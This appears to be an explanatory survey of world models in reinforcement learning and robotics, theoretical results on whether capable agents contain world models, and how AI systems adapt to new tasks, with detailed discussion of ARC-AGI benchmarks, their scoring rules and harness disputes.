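1. It learns from recorded moves to predict the next state and the reward.
2. It runs many possible action sequences through the model.
3. It adds up the predicted rewards for each sequence, counting later rewards for less.
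4. It takes the first action of the best sequence.
5. It observes what really happened and plans again from there.

A number called the discount factor, γ, sets how much less a later reward counts. With γ = 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its value for every move of delay. The value of a state is the best total that the agent can expect from there:

V(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ·V(s′)]

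Here r is the predicted reward and s′ is the predicted next state. Moving from C to D earns 1 immediately, so V(C) = 1. B is one move further from D, so V(B) = 0.9, and V(A) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the only alternative at A is an immediate reward of 0.5, the planner chooses the route to D.

A model-free learner stores values or habits, but no record of where actions lead. It learned its values when D was worth nothing, so they are all zero, and it has to find the reward by trying the route. In the simplest version, the first walk corrects the value of C, the second corrects B and the third corrects A. A learner that stores its old moves and retrains on them can avoid these walks if someone corrects the reward in its records, but it is then using those records as a model.

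The planner can correctly predict the result of combining recorded steps only if the state includes everything that affects what happens next. Suppose the door from B to C opens only for someone with a key, and the agent happened to be carrying one when it went through. If the state leaves out the key, the planner may later send the agent from A to C without one, and the agent will be unable to open the door even though every recorded move was accurate.

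Chaining also does not help with a step the agent has never taken. The world model must predict that step as any learned function predicts a new input, and it can fail for the same reasons.

### From Dyna to Dreamer

The main algorithms differ in when they use the model. In Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, an agent follows each real move with several imagined ones. It starts these from states it remembers and updates its stored values as if the moves were real. Imagined moves from C, B and A, in that order, would give A its value of 0.81. To choose a real move, the agent just looks up its stored values.

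Model-predictive control makes a new plan each time it acts. Engineers have used it in oil refineries since the 1970s, mostly with simple models of the plant. When the model is a neural network, the planner often draws random action sequences, predicts where each one leads, keeps the best, and draws the next batch close to those. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used 30 rounds of 300 sequences, or 9,000 sequences per plan.

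DeepMind's MuZero (2019) searches a branching tree of moves, as a chess program does, but nobody gives it the rules. It turns the board into a list of numbers and learns how each move changes the list. Training requires the numbers to support good predictions of the reward, the value and the best move, but not to describe the board. MuZero matched programs that knew the rules of Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and set a new record on Atari video games.

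Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in the same year, trains a policy on imagined episodes. The trained policy acts without search, which makes it fast. The third version, DreamerV3 (2023), learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples.

### When the goal changes

MuZero and Dreamer both learn to predict the rewards of their training task, so a new goal causes trouble even if the environment works exactly as before. Successor features, which André Barreto and colleagues proposed in 2016, avoid this by separating what a policy encounters from what it is worth. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as "arrives at C". For each policy, the agent learns the discounted total of every feature it will encounter:

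ψ(s) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]

where φₜ is the list of features on move t. The value of the policy under any weights w is then ψ(s)·w. From A, the policy that walks to D has totals of 1 for arriving at B, 0.9 for C and 0.81 for D. If D is worth 1 and the others nothing, the value is 0.81. If C is now worth 2 and D costs 1, it is 2 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.99, without any new experience or planning. But this only evaluates policies the agent already has. It can switch between them, but it cannot search for a new route as a planner can.

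*Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) keeps the planner but lets a user write a new reward rule, such as "reach the bottom-left room" instead of the top-right one. It does this by modifying DreamerV3 to predict a few named quantities, such as the agent's coordinates, and calculate the reward from those alone.

They tested this on 15 challenges in grid mazes, three-dimensional rooms and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Planning with the learned model reached the new goals in 75.6% of attempts. The same search with a perfect simulator reached them in 79.3%, so most failures came from the limited search rather than errors in the model. An ordinary DreamerV3 mostly failed to adapt, even after retraining on old experience with corrected rewards. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the modified model learned from the true coordinates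 during training and DreamerV3 did not. The method also works only for goals that someone can express in the chosen quantities.

### How errors in the model grow

The simulation lemma, which goes back to work that Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, limits how far a model's errors can distort the value of a plan. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R, and that for every state and action, the model's reward is off by at most ε₁ and its next-state distribution by at most ε₂. The second error is the largest difference between the true and predicted probability of any set of next states. For every policy, the predicted and true values then differ by at most

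ε₁/(1 − γ) + γ·ε₂·R/(1 − γ)²

The second term has a square because the model can predict a wrong next state at every step, and each error can spoil its predictions of all later rewards, which are worth at most R/(1 − γ) in total. The policy that looks best in the model may be worse than the policy that is actually best by up to twice this amount.

Suppose a walking robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, and nothing after a fall. It has a 1% chance of falling at each step, but its model leaves out falls. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the model values walking at 10, while the true value is about 9.2. With γ = 0.99, the model's value is 100 and the true value is about 50. The lemma allows gaps of up to 0.9 and 99, respectively. The same small error is therefore almost harmless to an agent that looks about ten steps ahead, but serious for one that looks a hundred steps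 ahead. Prediction errors also compound along an imagined sequence, though an agent that replans often can start again from what it actually observes.

The lemma's hardest condition to meet is that the model must be accurate for every state and action. Held-out data cannot confirm this, and a planner that searches through unfamiliar situations tends to choose plans that the model overvalues. If 1,000 plans are all worth 0 and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking plan will have an estimated value of about 3.2. Searching 10,000 such plans raises that estimate to about 3.9, but the chosen plan is still worth 0.

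A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty. MOPO, a method that Tianhe Yu and colleagues published in 2020 for learning from fixed records, trains several models on the same data and has the agent maximise

r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a)

where u measures how uncertain the models are and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL, from the same year, treats any state and action on which the models disagree too much as the end of the episode, with a low reward. Suppose a familiar plan has a predicted value of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.2, while an untried plan has a predicted value of 8 and an uncertainty of 4. With λ = 1, the agent chooses the familiar plan, by 4.8 to 4. With λ = 0.5, it chooses the untried one, by 6 to 4.9.

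If u is at least as large as the model's error, a strong enough penalty guarantees that a plan will do at least as well as its penalised score. But models that share a design and a data set can agree and still all be wrong. The penalty also steers the agent away from unfamiliar situations, including those where the model would have predicted correctly.

### Robots that imagine before they act

Since 2025, much of the work on world models has moved to robots, with models that predict camera images or compressed versions of them. The usual alternative is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps camera images and an instruction directly to movements. A VLA starts from a model trained on images and text and learns to imitate human demonstrations.

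*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamZero, a system from Nvidia with 14 billion weights that began as a generator of short videos. Given the camera view and an instruction, it generates the next 1.6 seconds of video together with the movements that would produce it. After the robot moves, real frames replace the generated ones, which keeps errors from building up. DreamZero generates one future and acts it out without comparing alternatives, so it is not a planner like the one that found the route to D.

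The researchers trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of recordings of people remotely operating a two-armed robot in 22 places, including homes and supermarkets. They then tested it on ten tasks absent from those recordings, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, with 80 attempts per model. Counting partly finished tasks, DreamZero's average progress was 39.5%, compared with 16.3% for vision-language-action models (VLAs) that had already trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots. In a second test, with a different robot and 20 tasks, DreamZero finished the task in nine of 40 attempts and the better of two VLAs in five.

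These tasks were absent from the robot data but probably not from the video generator's training data, since the web has plenty of videos of people untying their shoes. The result is therefore good evidence that knowledge from video can guide a robot's movements, but weaker evidence that the model can predict events unlike any it has seen. When the researchers added 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the tasks, with no record of how a robot should move, average progress on those nine rose from 38% to 54%, although the margins of error were wide. In most failures, the model generated a wrong video and the robot accurately carried it out.

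The system in *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 candidate movements. For each one, it draws the robot making the movement, predicts what the scene will look like, and measures how well that future matches the instruction. It makes these predictions in the internal code of a network that matches videos with text. It starts the movement with the best match and repeats the comparison every 20 steps.

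The simulated test has scenes with four cubes and three printed pictures. Each instruction names a cube and a destination, often indirectly, so the robot might have to recognise an animal or a landmark. The test used new pictures, cube colours and wording. The system solved 87% of 288 test tasks, down from 92% in training, while the average for ten vision-language-action models (VLAs) fell from 90% to 22%. When the system used real futures instead of predicted ones, it scored 93%, so prediction errors lowered the score by about six points. Without the predictor, it scored 9%, about what guessing among 12 movements would give.

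The 12 movements were the same in training and in the test. The VLAs usually picked up and placed a cube successfully, but chose the wrong cube or the wrong place. The experiment therefore shows that imagined futures can help a robot apply familiar movements to unfamiliar instructions, but not whether they help it find new movements.

*World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) comes closer to testing that. A vision-language model proposes a target for the robot's gripper, and a world model generates a video of the movement. The vision-language model then uses the video to correct the target, for example by raising it if the gripper is about to hit the rim of a basket. Finally, the system simulates movements to several nearby targets and picks the target with the best predicted outcome.

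In the real-world test, a robot arm had to put a green or a purple can into a basket. The researchers adapted the world model using only ten attempts with the green can, all of which failed. The table shows success rates in this test and three simulated ones.

| | Two tasks in a row | New layout | New task | New task, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA (π0.5) | 9.6% | 1.7% | 10% | 0% |
| Same planner without imagination | 42% | 37.7% | 40% | 10% |
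| Planner with imagination | 72% | 82% | 78% | 65% |

The second row matters most, because that planner had the same vision-language model and differed only in not using the world model. On the real robot, using the world model raised the number of successes from 4 to 26 out of 40 attempts. Failed attempts show what happens when a can hits a rim, which helps the planner avoid it, even though they are useless as examples to imitate. The system did not learn everything from ten failures, because the vision-language model could already recognise what a can in a basket should look like.

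The tasks in the "two tasks in a row" column resemble the route from A to D. The VLA had seen each task separately. It often completed the first but then stopped moving, because no demonstration showed how to get from the end of one task to the start of the next. The planner searched for a movement that would connect the two tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the advantage. When tasks differ only in their goals, a planner can learn something about all of them from every observed movement, whereas an imitator learns about only one task from each demonstration. They prove that after K training episodes, a planner's shortfall from the best possible result shrinks like 1/√K on every task, regardless of the number of tasks. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations an imitator needs grows in proportion to the number of tasks. The planner's guarantee is better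 only when there are very many tasks, and it assumes that the planner can recognise success on a task it has never attempted.

### Familiar states, unfamiliar actions

Nam and colleagues tested world models on goals that require new combinations of familiar states and actions. The models learned from recordings of experts at four simulated tasks, and the tests used eight variants of those tasks. In one task, Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. In a variant called Avoid-T, it has to move around without touching the block. Every position and movement in the variants lies within the range seen in training, but many of the combinations are rare there. For example, a Push-T expert far from the block nearly always moves towards it, so the recordings rarely show movement away from the block at that distance.

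That habit creates a problem for a model that is supposed to predict the effect of an action. If experts in state s choose action a with probability π(a | s), then what usually happens after s in the recordings is

Σ P(s′ | s, a)·π(a | s), summed over all actions a

A network can fit the recordings well by predicting this average and ignoring the action. It learns that the agent approaches the block, and then predicts an approach even when a planner is evaluating a move away. This is again the difference between observing and intervening, with the expert's habits corresponding to the patients' choices about the drug.

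The researchers looked for this by keeping the state fixed, replacing the recorded action with others, and measuring how much the prediction changed. It changed less where the experts had nearly always taken the same action. This fits the explanation, but it does not prove that the predictions were wrong.

The next table shows how often planning succeeded. The first two models work from images, and the third receives the true positions of all objects.

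| Task | Needs contact | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | True positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (in training) | yes | 85% | 85% | 93% |
| Avoid-T | no | 27% | 85% | 100% |
| Stack-T | yes | 46% | 32% | 71% |
| Insert-Peg (in training) | yes | 27% | 70% | 74% |
| Avoid-Peg | no | 28% | 74% | 92% |
| Extract-Peg | yes | 6% | 24% | 17% |

World models can fail on new pairings, but the failures follow a pattern. When given true positions instead of images, the models coped with all the variants in which the agent moves through free space, and did worse on every variant that required handling objects. Avoid-T is a free-space variant, so LeWorldModel's drop on it must have something to do with how it represents images. The Sensorimotor World Model, which must be able to infer the action taken between two successive images, did not drop on Avoid-T.

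The model with true positions predicted outcomes much less accurately in Extract-Peg, where its error over five time steps was 54 times as large as in the original task, so the problem was not only that contact tasks may be harder to plan. The planning method also had little chance to correct errors, because it carried out 25 actions before observing the scene again and could replan only once. A planner that observed the scene more often might have recovered from some of the errors.

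Free movement is easier to predict for much the same reason that 19 prices were enough to work out 100. The next position is roughly the current position plus the effect of the command, so a model can learn the two parts separately. During contact, the effect of a push depends on both where the gripper touches the block and how the block is turned. Nam and colleagues prove that predictions for new combinations are still reliable if each part of the next state depends on only a few inputs, training covered those inputs for the same kind of interaction, and the model learned the right rule for them. For example, a block on the far side of the table doesn't affect how a gripper moves through the air, so the model can predict the gripper's movement even if it has never seen that combination of block and gripper positions.

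Differences in data may explain part of the contrast with World Action Planner. For new tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave their world model exploratory or failed attempts, which include actions that an expert would not take. AnyGoal trained its models only on expert demonstrations. Random or clumsy actions break the link between a state and the action usually taken in it, as random assignment does in a trial. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

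### Does a capable agent have to contain a world model?

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an agent does not need an internal model, because it can keep looking at the world and reacting to it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this cannot be the whole story for a sufficiently general agent. If it can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its behaviour contains enough information to predict its environment. The theorem has these assumptions:

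- The environment has a finite number of states, at least two possible actions, and fixed probabilities for what each action does.
- The agent can see the full state, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The agent always makes the same choice in the same situation.
- Goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach the lever, pull it, then reach the door", or a choice between such sequences.
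- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. Someone who can only ask the agent what it would do for various goals can calculate an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals with 101 sub-goals, the estimate of that probability is within 0.07 of the true value, and with 10,001 sub-goals it is within 0.007.

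The proof offers the agent a bet. The agent can press a left button to bet that the door will open at most k times in 100 pulls of the lever, or a right button to bet that it will open more than k times. It can't influence how often the lever opens the door, so its only decision is which button to press. If k is 50, it should press the right button, because the door will probably open about 70 times. If k is 90, it should press the left. A perfect agent switches at k = 70, which reveals the probability of 0.7 before anyone has pulled the lever. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but if it is far off, it will fail at some of the bets. Richens and Everitt used a similar switching point to recover causal relations.

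The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices by such an agent need not reveal anything about the probabilities. Roughly, the agent has to identify the action most likely to work, but it does not have to estimate how likely that action is to work.

They also tested the method on agents that broke the assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was now the longest goal at which the agent did well on average.

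Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can see only in part. For an agent that randomises in a fully visible environment and can handle goals with 2n + 1 sub-goals, the bound is

√(2P(1 − P)·L / n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

This requires δ to be below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to choose a button wins half the time, which is always at least half the best possible chance of winning. It would therefore meet the standard for δ = ½ without knowing anything about the lever. For the lever with n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the new bound is again about 0.07, but the agent must be able to handle 201 sub-goals instead of 101. Cifuentes also shows that an agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original statement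 assumes.

These results show that competence implies knowledge. They do not show that an agent with a good world model will be competent, since it may still plan badly, and they do not explain how an agent could become general. Richens and colleagues stress that the results also do not show that the agent uses its knowledge to plan. Its choices reveal that knowledge, but it might have made them without imagining future outcomes.

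The knowledge can also miss rare events. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, the original bound with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 allows an error of 0.005, five times that probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard even if its world model gave the disaster zero probability.

Finally, the theorem covers new goals in an environment that stays the same, and achieving these takes less knowledge than coping with changes to the environment. Suppose a switch turns on two lamps, and the first lamp supplies power to the second. An agent can achieve any goal here if it knows that the switch turns on both. It needs to know which lamp powers the other only once something changes, such as someone unscrewing a bulb. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that cannot learn in advance how its environment works will have to learn while it acts, and can learn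 only as fast as the environment responds.

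## How do systems adapt to a task they meet for the first time?

The world models in the robot experiments learned from many hours of recordings, but people often need far less. Most people who learn that 2 becomes 4 and 3 becomes 9 will guess that 10 becomes 100 without being told the rule.

Much of the evidence on whether machines can adapt to a new task comes from ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. In the first two versions, each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with red, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule, so the solver has to work out each rule from that puzzle's examples.

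### Inferring the task from the prompt

One way to understand in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, is as Bayesian inference over tasks. The learner begins with a probability P(t) for every task t that it considers possible. It then shifts probability towards the tasks that fit the examples D, and weights each task's prediction accordingly:

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, t)·P(t | D), where P(t | D) is proportional to P(D | t)·P(t)

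Suppose the learner considers three rules: "double" with probability 50%, "add two" with 30% and "square" with 20%. The example 2 → 4 fits all three, so the probabilities stay the same and the best guess for 10 is 20. The example 3 → 9 rules out doubling, which gives 6, and adding two, which gives 5. Only "square" is left, so the learner now predicts 100 for 10.

In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues argued that learning to predict text can make a language model behave as if it kept an explicit list like this, even without one, because the model has to work out what kind of document it is continuing.

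The Bayesian account also implies a limit, since no example can raise a probability that starts at zero. In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on linear functions and tested them on new ones. Transformers trained on only a few functions behaved like a Bayesian learner that assigns zero probability to all others, and did badly on the new functions. Once the training functions were varied enough, the transformers did almost as well as the best possible method. But the new functions were still linear, so the transformers had learned to handle only one family of tasks.

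*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that language models relying on in-context learning alone, without reasoning or other adaptation during use, still did poorly on the first and easiest version of ARC-AGI as of March 2026.

### Training during the test

Test-time training changes the model's weights for the task at hand. For a puzzle with three example pairs, a typical procedure is:

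1. Hide the second grid of one pair and use the other two pairs as examples. Doing this for each pair in turn gives three practice questions with known answers.
2. Rotate and reflect all the grids. A square has eight orientations, so the three questions become 24. Swapping colours gives many more.
3. Train the model briefly on these questions.
4. Answer the real question, then restore the original weights before the next puzzle.

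Test-time training can teach the model something it did not learn from reading the prompt. But many rules can fit the same three examples, so the outcome still depends heavily on the model's earlier training. Test-time training was the breakthrough of the ARC Prize 2024 competition, where it reached 53.5% on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The 2025 winner, NVARC, combined it with a large supply of artificial puzzles.

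Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, used a small transformer with no earlier training. It started from random weights and trained for an hour and a half on all the puzzles together, including the examples from the test puzzles but not their answers. Each puzzle had its own learned vector, which the network could use to identify the rule to apply. The network solved 44% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. According to Vakde, every concept in the test puzzles also appears somewhere in the training puzzles, so the network mostly needed to recombine familiar concepts.

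### Searching for a program

A program induction system writes candidate rules as programs, runs each on the examples, and discards those that give a wrong answer. In the number example, only "square" passes both tests, and the system can then apply it to any number.

"Square" was the only match because the list of candidate programs was short. The rule 5x − 6 also turns 2 into 4 and 3 into 9, but it turns 10 into 44 instead of 100. Program induction therefore needs a way to rank the programs that fit the examples, and it usually favours short ones. A common choice is to give a program of L bits a starting probability proportional to 2^(−L). If "square" takes 4 bits and "5x − 6" takes 12, "square" starts out 2⁸ = 256 times as probable.

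The other difficulty is the number of candidate programs. With 100 basic operations, there are 100 million programs that apply four in a row and a trillion that apply six. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, searched through combinations of hand-written operations by brute force and solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, which runs such a search without any neural network. It looks for programs that describe the examples as compactly as possible. Starting from a set of candidates, it repeatedly varies the better ones, using simple pattern detectors to guide what it tries. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 test. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035.

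Case and Danger also combined it with NVARC, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. NVARC had won the year before with 24.03%. Those scores may come from different hidden puzzles, but the gain suggests that symbolic search solves some puzzles that the neural network does not. Case and Danger do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

### Starting from a known task

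A system can also adapt by analogy. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a cannon whose test shots had speeds from 30 to 60, but whose next target requires a speed of 65. If a network predicts the path directly from the speed, its predictions tend to level off at the edge of its data, so its predicted shot falls short.

One method treats a new task as a known task, called the anchor, plus a known change. A network trains on pairs of old tasks and learns how a shot's path changes between them, for example when the speed rises from 55 to 60. To predict the path at 65, it starts from the path at 60 and applies a change of +5. Both the anchor and the change occurred in training, so the network only needs to combine familiar parts.

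That combination can still go wrong. At an angle of 45 degrees with no air resistance, raising the speed from 55 to 60 metres per second adds about 59 metres to the shot, while raising it from 60 to 65 adds about 64. A network that repeated the earlier increase would predict a distance about 5 metres too short, so it has to learn how the effect of a change depends on the anchor.

If nobody specifies the anchor and the change, the system searches for the pair that best explains the few examples it has. Ousherovitch and Wang tested this on 200 new combinations of familiar string operations, such as interlacing a word with its reverse and then removing the vowels. A language model that saw only examples of the combined task got 19.8% right. Having the model write out its reasoning and taking the most common of 16 answers raised this to 30.2%, and the analogy method reached 45.3%. The system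 scored 76% when told which operations to combine, so much of the remaining difficulty was in identifying them.

The method needs labels during training that specify how the tasks are related. It also cannot adapt to a task that requires a kind of change it has never encountered.

### ARC-AGI-2: from 24% to 91%

Most puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, combine two or more rules. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), systems in the annual competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, get two attempts at each test grid and must get every cell right. They have 12 hours for 240 hidden puzzles, on four modest graphics processors with no internet access.

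The winning score on the private puzzles was 24.03% in 2025 (ARC Prize, 2025). In 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and three other teams also passed the 85% needed for the grand prize (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model work separately on each puzzle, writing programs and testing them. A further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. This is program induction with much better guesses, because a model trained on a great deal of code can propose a plausible program without trying millions of others. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) had already identified the repeated improvement of candidate solutions, which it calls the refinement loop, as the defining theme of the previous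 year's contest.

Better guesses also required a better model. NVARC's model had 4 billion weights, while Frieder's had 176 billion. At the usual 16 bits per weight, Frieder's would take up 352 gigabytes of memory, but the four permitted processors have 96 gigabytes between them. To make the model fit, Frieder removed parts of it and stored many of its weights with three bits each. The submission also used reinforcement learning, and Frieder attributes the result to many such choices together.

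Some of the rise may reflect training on similar puzzles. According to the foundation's paper, a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The hidden test puzzles may then closely resemble ones the model has already practised on. The foundation suspects that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, intentionally or not. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which named the colours that the numbers in an ARC puzzle stand for in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This shows that the model knew the format, but not that it had seen that puzzle's particular rules before.

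### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles of earlier versions with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win, so the player has to produce its own examples by trying actions and seeing what happens.

The designers tried to limit how much prior knowledge helps. The games rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later ones require players to combine what they learned in earlier levels. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are for testing commercial models, and 55 are for the competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones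 and work differently by design.

For comparison, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco. Each player had one attempt at a game. The foundation calls the games 100% solvable by humans, meaning only that at least two people finished each one. Players finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who played one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another.

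A system's score depends on how many actions it takes. If h is the median number of actions among the people who completed a level, and a is the number the system took, the level score is

(h/a)², with an upper limit of 115%

A system that takes 20 actions to complete a level that took people 10 scores 25% on that level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more, and a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a game with five levels, a system that completes only the first three can score at most (1 + 2 + 3)/(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 40%.

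The scoring has been revised and criticised. The baseline was originally the second-best player, but in at least one level a lucky early choice decided who could finish in the fewest moves, so the foundation switched to the median. It also raised the upper limit from 100% to 115%, so that one slow level would not pull down the score for an otherwise excellent game. The baseline still leaves out everyone who failed the level, so 100% is well above average human performance. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

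Squaring also makes low scores hard to interpret. A system that finishes every level with twice the human number of actions gets 25%, less than a system that plays three levels perfectly and then gets stuck. To save money, the foundation stops official runs at five times the human median for a level. It calls the effect negligible because a solution that slow would earn under 4% anyway. That is true of the level itself, but a stopped system also loses the chance to play later levels.

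Only moves count, so thinking carries no penalty. GPT-6 Astra's best run on 55 games cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid people about $13 per attempt.

### From under 1% to 100%

In March, the best of four frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The foundation then examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which also scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) summarises the models' errors. They noticed what an action did but did not fit it into a general rule, mistook the game for a familiar one, or finished an early level without learning a rule that helped on the next.

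The table shows commercial models' later results on the 55 hidden games. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes in its replies. The provider adapter uses the developer's own system to preserve hidden reasoning between moves and summarise long histories.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
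| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the December ones from Faisal. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many actions on average. Models that can run offline on a single graphics processor are further behind. The best competition entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on the private games.

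### Writing down the rules

The successful agents turn their observations into explicit rules. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each game. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", records a planned sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Others list positions, the direction the player faces and the effect of each control.

Agents that can run code often write the game itself as a program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness called Schema on this idea, which they describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The agent decides which coloured cells make up an object, writes a program for how objects respond to actions, and plans inside the program. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) uses a similar method and asks the agent to keep simplifying its program. In a simple maze,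 the process might go like this:

1. The agent presses a key three times and a blue square moves right each time. It writes the rule "this key adds 1 to the square's column".
2. On the fourth press, the square stays where it is, next to a grey cell. The program predicted a move, so it is wrong.
3. The agent adds "unless the next cell is grey" and replays all four presses. The program now reproduces every frame.
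4. It suspects that a yellow cell is the exit and searches for a route in the program, which costs no moves in the game.
5. It follows the route and stops if the game does anything unexpected.

Replaying old moves only tests a rule against what has already happened. "Unless the next cell is grey" and "at most three moves to the right" both fit the four presses, just as "square" and "5x − 6" both fitted the two numbers. Simplifying the program helps choose between such rules, but the agent can also try the key somewhere else and see which rule fails, which a learner with fixed examples cannot do.

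GPT-6 Astra did much of this unprompted when it had access to code. In a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. A separate program compared its predictions with what the game showed.

Rodionov tested whether an explicit program is necessary by having four versions of a coding agent play the 25 public games. The first had to keep only a written description of each game. The second had to maintain a program, the third also had to simplify it, and the fourth had to simplify it and check it against every recorded frame. All four could use code at any time. The table shows their scores with two models, each at two levels of reasoning effort.

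| Model and effort | Description | Program | Simplified | Simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The version with checks performed best every time, sometimes narrowly, but used far more computing. Requiring a program without checks made little difference or worsened results. Each version played each game only once per setting, so the small gaps may be due to chance. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agent with only a written description finished every level and took 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. A strong enough model can apparently determine when a program is worth writing.

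### Does the credit belong to the model or the harness?

The gap between the two harnesses started a dispute in July. OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness handicapped its models. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

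The foundation used a plain harness because a high score with a specialised one could reflect how well the designer's strategy happened to suit a game. Before launch, researchers built harnesses around three of the public games, and the foundation then tried them on the rest. One raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that were not developed for the test and are available to every customer. The foundation now publishes both scores.

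GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the public games show how much the surrounding software can matter. The same weights scored 13.3% in the official harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's settings, 95.4% in Schema and about 99% in Rodionov's agent with checks. The higher figures are somewhat inflated. Zeng and colleagues replayed games that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, and the public games were available before the model came out. NVIDIA (2026) advertised a rise from 30% to 100% for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness, but the 100% was for the easier public games and the two runs were done under different conditions.

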